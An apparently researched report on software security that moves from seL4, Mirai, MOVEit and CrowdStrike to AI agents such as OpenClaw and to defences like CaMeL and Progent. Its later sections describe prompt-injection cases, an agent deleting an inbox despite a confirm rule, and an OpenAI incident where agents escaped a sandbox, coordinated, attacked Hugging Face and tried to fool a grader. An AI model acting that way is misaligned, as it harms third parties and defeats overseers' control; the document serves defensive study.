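Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain, whereas a mathematical proof can, for the properties it covers. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small version of the part of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes its 10,000 lines of code and the computer-checked proofs about them. One proof shows that no program running on seL4 can change data unless its permissions allow it.

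The US military research agency DARPA tested seL4 on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional attackers first spent six weeks trying to break into ordinary versions of the vehicles, with access to all the source code. They took control of a small drone in flight. They could also have crashed Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, or sent it wherever they liked.

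Engineers then divided the software on each aircraft's mission computer into compartments. They put the code that talked to the ground station in one, and the camera software and an ordinary copy of Linux in another. They did not try to remove every flaw from Linux, and they gave the attackers administrator access to the Linux compartment, as if a break-in had already succeeded. In six weeks the attackers destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

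In February 2017 Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls. The drone also withstood hackers at the DEF CON conference in 2021, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team.

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and eleven to prove correct, plus nine for research on the proof tools. The proof has about 48 lines for every line of code. But other engineers can use the kernel without repeating that effort, and Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of adapting the helicopter.

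A proof also depends on its assumptions, as qmail's safety did. The HACMS proofs relied on the hardware working correctly. CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, had bugs in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. Isolation doesn't stop every attack either. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes one that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach or only by software that monitors the drone as it runs.

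### Mirai's cameras and routers

Security cameras have a narrower job than almost any computer, but a program called Mirai still took some over in 2016. It spread between internet-connected devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. According to Computerworld, Mirai searched the internet for devices with an open remote-login service, then tried 61 common combinations of username and password. Manufacturers had set these defaults, and many owners had never changed them.

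Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. At its peak it controlled more than 600,000, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The web host OVH reported attacks of over 1 terabit per second.

The devices were sold for narrow purposes, but they usually contained a small version of Linux that could run an attacker's program and send traffic anywhere. A camera only has to send video to its owner, so a router that blocked all its other traffic would have made a hijacked camera nearly useless for these attacks.

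Owners had little reason to notice. A terabit per second spread over 600,000 devices is less than 2 megabits per second each, the camera could still show its picture, and the damage fell on other people. Owners who did find out often couldn't install a fix, because many of the devices had no way to receive one remotely.

### Security appliances and MOVEit

Many companies buy specialised devices to protect their networks. A firewall filters traffic, and a VPN appliance lets employees connect from outside. Strangers on the internet can send data to these devices, and whoever controls one may be able to reach the whole internal network.

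Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) summarises a study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. In 31% of them, attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities, the most common method. Eclypsium, which sells security for network devices, reports from the full study that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches accounted for 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% in the previous year's edition. Part of the rise came from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases.

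ASIS International reports a larger figure from the 2025 edition, in which VPNs and devices at the edge of the network made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited vulnerabilities, up from 3%. The 22% is not directly comparable with the smaller figure because it leaves out breaches that began with a stolen password or a phishing email. Neither is a failure rate for appliances, because that would require knowing how many are in use.

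These devices are hard to maintain. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws in the 2025 study, and the median time to fix them was 32 days. Ordinary monitoring software often can't run on the devices. Pat Opet, head of security at the bank JPMorganChase, blamed old designs inside devices that customers can't inspect. He said half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank dealt with in the past year were on devices at the edge of its network.

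File-transfer products have had similar trouble. MOVEit Transfer is built only to let organisations exchange files securely. In May 2023 the criminal group Clop used an SQL injection flaw to steal files from MOVEit customers' servers, and more than 2,000 organisations lost data. Verizon's study the following year found that breaches through exploited vulnerabilities had nearly tripled, and Telecompetitor's *Verizon Data Breach Report* names MOVEit as one of the most notable causes. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) still lists file-transfer systems and edge appliances among the targets of major ransomware campaigns.

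A file-transfer server has to accept outside connections and hold confidential files, so its job requires much of the access a thief wants. Its owner can still reduce the possible loss by deleting each file soon after the recipient downloads it.

### Monoculture and shared platforms

Relying on one general platform can also be risky. Seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, because an attack that works on one Windows computer can work on nearly all of them. This is known as the monoculture argument, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. eWeek recalled three years later that they had proposed software diversity as the answer. Peter Gutmann, a co-author, told the NZ Herald that the problem would be the same if everyone used Linux.

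The Mirai malware infected routers, cameras and printers from many manufacturers because the devices all shipped with default passwords that were easy to guess. Buying different brands therefore helps only if the systems have different weaknesses, and each extra system needs someone to maintain it.

The danger on a shared platform may come from one stolen secret rather than a flaw in every copy of the software. In 2023 a group linked to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group used it to forge login tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, and read mail at 22 of them, including the US State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. Stronger passwords would not have protected customers, because Microsoft's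 service accepted the forged tokens as genuine. The State Department noticed the theft in detailed logs that many customers did not have, and Microsoft then blocked the key for everyone.

CrowdStrike's Falcon, a specialised program that detects break-ins, caused the largest recent failure on Windows computers without any attack. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected less than 1% of Windows machines, though people often cite it as an example of monoculture. Although Falcon has only one job, it could do this much damage because it had the highest privileges on many important computers.

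The CrowdStrike outage also shows the danger of automatic updates, which had protected most WordPress sites. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when an update repairs a flaw, a longer wait gives attackers more time to exploit it. Patchstack estimates that attackers first exploit the most heavily attacked WordPress flaws a median of five hours after disclosure. A short trial on a few machines, followed by a quick release to the rest, would guard against both problems.

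### What good records have in common

Whether a program has one job or many doesn't explain these outcomes. The permissions of the program and the speed of repairs explain more.

| Software | Range of jobs | What a flaw could expose | How repairs arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress core | Broad | The whole website | Automatically for serious flaws |
| WordPress plugin | Narrow | The whole website | From its developer, if still active |
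| qmail | Narrow | User accounts, but not root | From whoever packages it |
| Camera that Mirai infected | Narrow | The whole device | Often not at all |
| Camera software on Little Bird | Narrow | Its own compartment | The flight is safe without them |

Limiting privileges has the clearest effect. It contained attackers even when they already controlled the camera software on Little Bird, and it kept the qmail attack from reaching root. The plugins and Mirai's cameras had no comparable barrier.

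Small programs have fewer places for mistakes, and seL4's small size made its proof possible. But qmail was small too, and its flaw remained for years after Guninski reported it, so a program also needs a maintainer who will reconsider old assumptions.

Repairs then have to reach the people who use the software. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. A full fix took a median of 43 days. A company that updates a bespoke agent by hand at that pace will be too late if the agent uses a popular library that attackers target within hours. Flaws in the company's own code may attract less attention, because automated attacks usually target software that many sites share.

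Outsiders find flaws that maintainers miss, as they did with the paid plugins, but someone has to read their reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says some programmes that reward researchers for reporting flaws have had to close because of a backlog of reports, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. A company with one part-time developer for its agent would struggle even more with that many reports.

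These patterns come from a few famous cases, so they can't show how much each factor contributes on its own. seL4, for example, had a small codebase, strict permissions, years of expert attention and a formal proof of correctness all at once.

### Where the analogy with agents breaks down

Much of this record applies directly to the software around an agent, but not to the language model itself. The flaws in agent connectors described earlier are ordinary software flaws, and the same habits prevent them.

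Small code is a weaker sign of safety in an agent than in a mail server, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its model. An expert can read qmail's code and point to the line where the counter wraps round. Reading all the code of a small agent such as NanoClaw shows what its tools can do, but not which of them the model will use after reading an attacker's message, and nobody can work that out from the model's parameters.

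Repairs to a model are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. Once WordPress had corrected its two flaws, the July attack no longer worked on any updated site, however often someone tried it. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so even a fully updated agent remains open to attack. An active maintainer and automatic updates still help, since newer models have generally been harder to hijack.

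Ordinary programs don't usually try to work around an obstacle. If qmail lacks permission to open a file, it reports an error. An agent may try another tool, as the agents that skipped a broken scanner did. Excess permissions that an ordinary program would never use can therefore be dangerous in an agent, even when nobody attacks it.

The helicopter trial avoids some of these difficulties because its engineers assumed that an attacker already controlled the camera software. David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to assume much the same about an agent's language model.

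That approach works less well when the agent's job depends on the model's judgement. The hijacked camera software could at worst send false data to the program that directed the flight, and that program checked the data before using it. Software can check a position or a speed against known limits, but it can't check the CV screener's scores that way. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar limit to its own method, which brings diminishing returns when security depends on trusted components that are too large or too numerous. The screener's language model is such a component, because the employer has to trust its judgement.

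## General agents with broad access: OpenClaw and the Hugging Face break-in

Many users of OpenClaw let one language model reach most of their digital life, whereas the engineers who protected the Little Bird helicopter locked its camera software in a compartment. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. It can manage email and calendars, run programs, browse the web and talk to its owner through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has access to everything. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this is a fundamental tension, because more access makes such an assistant both more interesting and more dangerous.

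### How a message becomes an action

Suppose a user texts OpenClaw, asking it to find a hotel confirmation in their email and add the dates to their calendar. The message first reaches the Gateway, the program that connects the chat apps to the model, and the Gateway checks who sent it. According to OpenClaw's security guide, a stranger who writes to the assistant normally gets a pairing code, and the Gateway ignores their messages until the owner approves it.

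*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) describes the next steps. The software combines the message with the earlier conversation, stored memories and the results of previous actions. The model reads this and writes either a reply or a tool call, such as an inbox search. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which can then choose another action.

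Checking the sender doesn't protect the assistant from what it reads while doing a task. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists three ways an attacker can get in: a message, content such as a web page or an email, and a malicious skill. Skills are add-ons that let OpenClaw work with other applications. Developers publish them on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and OpenClaw advises users to treat them as trusted code.

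As of May 2026, OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. The sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, was optional. OpenClaw said it intentionally left approval prompts off by default for users who trust their own assistant. It also advised users to start with the least access that works, and supplied a stricter configuration that blocks commands and file access.

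### What went wrong

By default the Gateway accepts connections only from the owner's own computer, but some owners opened it to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of exposed control panels in a quick search, according to a Twitter/X post quoted by Krebs on Security. Anyone who found a misconfigured panel could read months of private messages and the assistant's configuration file, including every password and key it used. They could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name and change incoming messages before the owner saw them.

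Later counts were much higher. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, over 30,000 of them with material security risks. Attackers could use known methods to run their own code on more than 15,000 installations, about 3% of the total. The others may have required a password or had the latest fixes, so the 500,000 is not a count of victims.

Claw Times summarises an audit of ClawHub that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 listed, or 12%. A skill runs with all the assistant's permissions, so a malicious one doesn't need to trick the model. The malicious share of installed skills could be much lower if most people chose well-known ones. In June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new finds, including two programs that steal information from Macs.

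*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Snyk on more than 280 skills that exposed API keys and personal information. OpenClaw can also leak secrets without any skill. From a user's report on Reddit, Akhond and colleagues reconstructed one route, in which a user asks OpenClaw to debug a project and it opens the configuration files to look for the fault, then repeats the passwords it finds there in its answer.

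In the best-known failure, which involved no attacker, an OpenClaw agent began deleting its user's inbox in February 2026. The user, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told it to confirm before acting. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her Mac mini to end it.

Other failures came from ordinary software flaws. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 that an attacker could exploit by getting a user to click a malicious link.

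### What a narrow tool set would have prevented

| Failure | Immediate cause | Effect of a narrow, fixed tool set |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panel | The owner opened it to the internet | Fewer passwords and messages to steal |
| Malicious link | A software flaw | Less for the attacker to reach |
| Malicious skill | The owner installed a stranger's code | Prevented, if only the designers can add tools |
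| Passwords in an answer | The agent read files that contained them | Prevented, if it can't open those files |
| Deleted inbox | The agent ignored a written rule | Prevented, if it has no tool for deleting |

In the first two cases, a narrow agent could have had the same flaw, but the loss would have been smaller. Carroll and Curry got in through McHire's administrator page even though the McHire chatbot could do almost nothing.

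Yue's case is the clearest argument for giving an agent fewer tools. An assistant that tidies an inbox could move messages to an archive folder, which the owner can reverse, instead of deleting them. If it needs to delete messages, software can hold each batch until the owner confirms, whereas Yue's rule existed only as text for the model to read. A stop button also works better if it cuts off the tools directly, because the model may not act on a message telling it to stop.

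A narrow agent helped cause one of the incidents involving OpenClaw. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort bug reports, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. Krebs on Security recounts that in January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The sorting agent could install software, which its job did not require.

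Akhond and colleagues identified 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Most were access control failures, exposed data, injection and unsafe command execution. They did not check whether attackers could exploit each one. They concluded that fixing bugs one at a time would not be enough, because the problems came from repeatedly letting untrusted material pass between the model, its memory and its tools.

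A test of AutoClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, also suggests that broad tools help an attacker get started. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 102 of 205 attacks succeeded. The agent was more likely to help with early steps, such as exploring the computer or downloading an attacker's files, than with destructive ones. These steps can look like normal work for a general assistant, but an agent that only manages a calendar has no reason to download a program.

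### Repairs and remaining risks

OpenClaw's developers fixed many flaws quickly. SecurityWeek reported that version 2026.2.17, in February, had no known unfixed vulnerabilities with official CVE numbers. But a huge number of people still used older versions, which attackers were exploiting. Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0* puts the project's usual pace at 106 releases in 230 days, so an owner who updated monthly would skip about 13 releases each time.

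In OpenClaw's own account of its security work, Steinberger writes that the project received 1,309 vulnerability reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. It published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. It published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical. He complains that many reports only described the assistant doing what it is meant to do, such as running commands.

The rejection rate is partly due to how the project defines a vulnerability. It normally closes a report about prompt injection unless the attacker also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other enforced limit. This makes sense for deciding which code to repair. But if a malicious email makes an assistant with no such limits delete files, the user still loses the files, even though the report is "invalid". Yue's deleted inbox would probably not count as a vulnerability either.

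Steinberger makes a similar complaint about *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad command-line access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He has a point about the guardrails, but the May guide describes a default with the sandbox off and no approval needed for commands, so part of the setup was close to what an ordinary user had.

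The project has since moved features out of its core into plugins, improved its testing and added maintainers, some of them paid by companies that use it. ClawHub's moderators closed more than 700 cases in one month, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. Screening therefore also takes up honest developers' time.

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists two as high severity and none as critical, and reports that the developers fixed every one they could act on. One recurring fault let an agent in the middle of a long task keep using access that its owner had withdrawn. Days after that report, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in the Slack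 connector.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, won't set up an installation that would be open to the network without a login. This should prevent new cases like those O'Reilly found. The release also lets several people share a session, but *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the developers don't consider the sharing controls a security boundary. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per assistant. If a whole company can message an assistant, each employee can steer it with the same permissions.

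The current defaults are fairly cautious about who can reach the assistant. OpenClaw's *Security* lists local-only connections, pairing codes for strangers and allowlists for group chats. Ready-made container images, however, accept outside connections by default. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across apps and conversations unless the owner restricts it, so it could read something in a private chat and send it to a public one.

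### NanoClaw and the single-folder bot

Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer, responded to OpenClaw's risks by writing a smaller assistant, NanoClaw. He released it on 31 January 2026 with a core of about 500 lines of code. OpenClaw had nearly 400,000 lines and relied on hundreds of outside software packages. Cohen told VentureBeat that nobody reviews a program of that size, but that a security team could audit NanoClaw in an afternoon.

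NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment where it can open only the folders its owner has connected. A hijacked agent that handles a family group chat can't read the work agent's folder, but it can still do damage inside its own container. Cohen's company uses an agent called Andy to manage its sales pipeline, and staff forward WhatsApp notes and emails to it. Because Andy's job includes updating the sales records, an instruction hidden in a forwarded email could make it change them.

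The 500 lines also leave out the container software and Anthropic's agent toolkit, which NanoClaw depends on, so an auditor who reads only those lines has to trust both.

Owners customise NanoClaw by changing its code. Someone who wants Telegram instead of WhatsApp asks an AI coding assistant to rewrite their copy. This keeps out features they don't use, along with any flaws in them, but it makes each copy bespoke software, with the maintenance problems of abandoned custom code. If Cohen fixed a flaw in how NanoClaw handles messages, owners with identical copies could all install the same update. But if an AI had rewritten that part differently for each owner, someone would have to adapt the fix to every copy. An owner might also have introduced a flaw that nobody else has, and no outside researcher would see it.

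In *Why I Built My Own AI Assistant*, another developer, elarkk, describes building a narrower assistant with Claude Opus in about two hours. It files voice notes, finds connections between ideas and writes daily summaries. It keeps its notes in a single Google Drive folder and accepts Telegram messages only from its owner. It can't send email or run commands on the owner's computer.

This bot has no connection to an inbox, so it could not repeat Yue's accident, though it could still damage the notes. Its safety also depends on what enforces the folder limit, which elarkk doesn't explain. If Google enforces it, someone who steals the bot's access token can reach only that folder, but if only the bot's own code does, the thief may be able to reach the whole Drive.

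The bot already collects its owner's GitHub activity for the summaries. Elarkk wants to add a calendar and perhaps email summaries, but is wary of scope creep. Email would let strangers send text to the model for the first time. Elarkk also wonders whether people who can't program could build such a tool. Building it may be getting easier for them, but they would still have to recognise when an added feature makes it unsafe.

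| | OpenClaw | NanoClaw | Single-folder bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on damage | Settings chosen by the owner | Folders connected to each container | One folder, no email or commands |
| Who looks for flaws | Companies, researchers and many users | Anyone, for the shared core | The owner |
| Who repairs them | The project, if the owner updates | The project for the core, the owner for changes | The owner |

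### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did far more damage than deleting an inbox, and no outsider had hijacked them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had one task and worked in a sandbox that was supposed to block internet access. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The agents also used that service to post discoveries for one another.

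METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained some private data. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

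The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the expected answers by cheating. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer, in case it rejected answers without a genuine solution. OpenAI's scorer did not check for genuine solutions, and the attack gained the agents nothing.

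OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A team there had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how important that sighting was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

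METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in, so the evidence on those points comes from OpenAI. Agent misbehaviour does not seem unique to OpenAI, though. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

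### Limits that might have stopped it

These agents were nominally narrow in some ways. Each had a single task and was supposed to have minimal network access. But the task was to break into software, so the agent needed to write and run its own programs. Restricting it to a short list of permitted commands would have made the test impossible.

Network limits look more promising. The agents escaped through a shared service that could reach the internet for them, and because they shared it, they could also use it to cooperate. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned of this danger in shared mechanisms. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into each sandbox and connected the sandbox to nothing else. This would have closed both known routes, though someone would have had to predict which packages each task needed, and an agent might still have found a flaw in the sandbox itself. OpenAI has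 since added controls intended to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks.

Some limits determine when an agent stops. Agents using a very large amount of computation for reasoning accounted for most of the incident, and many of them were working on tasks that might have had no solution. A smaller computation budget would have ended some runs earlier. OpenAI is now also training its models to ask for help or stop when a task looks broken or impossible.

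The safeguards in OpenAI's products might have prevented much of the attack. In a later test, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A similar reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven, who would have far fewer partners but could still be dangerous if one of them found a way in.

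OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring system it now uses, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That system was not running on these tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the affected work after an alert if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

### The case for general assistants

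OpenClaw gets far more scrutiny than a private bot would. Trail of Bits audited it, and the security company AISLE says its AI system found and helped fix 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed at the time. The project's many vulnerability reports don't prove that it is safer than a bespoke agent, since nobody has counted the flaws in a comparable set of private bots.

Fixes to a shared product can also reach many people at once. OpenClaw's developers fixed serious flaws within days or weeks, while users of Anthropic's archived SQLite connector had to patch their own copies. People who don't install updates benefit less, but the developer of a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT can update the service for everyone.

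General assistants often run on strong models, which tend to resist injection better. OpenClaw recommends the best current model for any agent that has tools and warns against small or old ones, but the owner chooses. The setup program in version 2.0 looks for AI services the owner already has, and may offer a model that runs on their own computer. A general assistant with a weak model has broad access and poor resistance to attack.

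The least tested argument is that a capable general model can notice when a request makes no sense. The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for this. Some agents read the message board, recognised that the others were hacking a real company and refused to take part. One took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But recognising a bad action did not reliably prevent it. Hundreds of agents joined, including one that first objected and then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

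A general assistant may also have information that a narrow one lacks. Utah's renewal system can't react to a blood test result it doesn't receive, whereas an assistant with the patient's full medical record might notice that a drug had become dangerous. A payments bot may accept an invoice that looks correct, while an assistant that can read the user's email might find that they cancelled the order last week. These examples are plausible, but we lack a test that compares how often narrow and general agents object to the same mistaken requests.

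An assistant needs broad access to information to notice such a problem, but not broad power to act. It could read the cancelled order and warn the user without being able to make or change a payment. It would still handle private data alongside strangers' emails, so its owner would need to strictly limit where it can send anything.

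## General agents whose permissions are cut for each task

A general assistant could have a narrow agent's main protection if software cut its permissions at the start of each task. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox, for example, would not be able to send money. One team could then maintain a single assistant for everybody.

A permanent set of permissions can't match what each task needs. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week with a request to summarise the inbox. The refund needs the payment tool, but during the summary that tool could only help an attacker steal money. A permanent rule has to allow payments during both tasks or neither. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the same point about deleting a file, which may be routine cleanup or sabotage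 depending on who asked for it and why.

### The tool filter

An early version of the idea appeared in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks used for several of the earlier results. It combines 97 tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to email a security code to the attacker. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked.

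With the tool filter, the model reads the request and lists the tools it needs before it sees any other data. The software then removes all other tools. An agent counting appointments can't email the code because it has no tool for sending email.

The attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against GPT-4o with the filter. Without it, they succeeded about half the time, although the paper gives 47.7% in one table and 57.7% in another. Under attack, the agent completed 56% of its tasks with the filter and 50% without it.

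In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which can also send money to an attacker. If half of the attacks in these cases succeeded and the filter stopped every attack in the remaining cases, the overall success rate would be about 8%, close to the measured 7.5%. The filter therefore seems to work very well when the task and the attack require different tools, but hardly at all when they require the same ones.

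Cutting permissions for each task also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example because the user has asked it to do whatever an email says. In a long conversation, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a later task that gives the agent the tool the attack needs.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, controls both the choice of tools and the data in each tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain the system's parts in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the project plan to Bob, whose address is in the team's notes.

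1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. The program opens the plan and the notes, has a quarantined model find Bob's address in the notes, and sends the plan to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each line. The privileged model never sees the plan or the notes.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Bob's address has the notes as its source. The plan's readers are the members of the project team.
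4. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the recipient, the attachment and their labels. The policy is a small piece of ordinary code that allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. An instruction to delete the plan does nothing, because the program has no line that deletes files. But an instruction to give Eve's address instead of Bob's reaches the quarantined model, which may return the wrong address. The basic dual LLM pattern would then send Eve the plan. CaMeL's policy can block the email because Eve isn't allowed to read the plan, but it lets the email through if the attacker substitutes the address of someone else on the team.

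CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it may stop a task halfway. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects a computer, a step that requires approval. If the program doesn't ask for approval, CaMeL detects this only after the whole investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the model, which can repair the program.

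### The cost of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces usefulness when a coordinating agent hands professional tasks to four specialised agents. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

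The researchers also had to describe in advance what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes code to process results it will never see. Someone has to do this once for each tool, and presumably again whenever a connector's output format changes.

Another test suggests a larger loss in task completion. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% on new cases, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which screens text before the agent reads it, let 7.5% of attacks through and kept task completion at 90%. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences of this kind.

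CaMeL gives strong protection even without policies, because the program alone fixes which actions the agent can take. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these older attacks are a poor test of how much the newest models need it.

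The few successful attacks exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a third agent that sends messages. CaMeL protects all three agents, but the third receives the summary as part of its instructions, so its privileged model reads the attacker's text and adds a line that emails the applicants' details to a stranger.

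Splitting work among narrow agents can therefore create a vulnerability that no single agent has. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed it by sending instructions and data through separate channels and using software to keep the labels attached. No attacks succeeded with this design, but the agents' average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

A smaller leak may remain even in a single agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop, which does not track the information that passes through it.

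### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, but checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and the values it may receive. For example, a rule may allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A model then proposes new rules that let the agent read emails, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that name. But if one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may propose allowing that too.

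Progent doesn't have to work out which proposals are malicious. It checks only whether a proposal adds permissions. Let A be the set of tool calls that the current rules allow, and A′ the set that the proposed rules would allow. A solver, which is a program for logical problems, tests whether

A′ ⊆ A,

meaning that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. If this holds, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. An injection may completely fool the model that writes the rules, but it still can't add a permission without approval.

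Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling approval on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules written from the request and never changed | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, with every new permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every new permission | 0% |

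Automatically approving updates to the rules worked better than leaving them unchanged, probably because the updates also narrowed permissions. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so a human reviewer would have had few decisions to make. But the 0% result depends on a reviewer with strong security awareness who rejects malicious addresses, and many users would be less careful.

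Progent's evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs. It therefore can't stop many near-target injections, which change a detail of the user's task instead of adding a new task.

### ClawGuard's limits for OpenClaw

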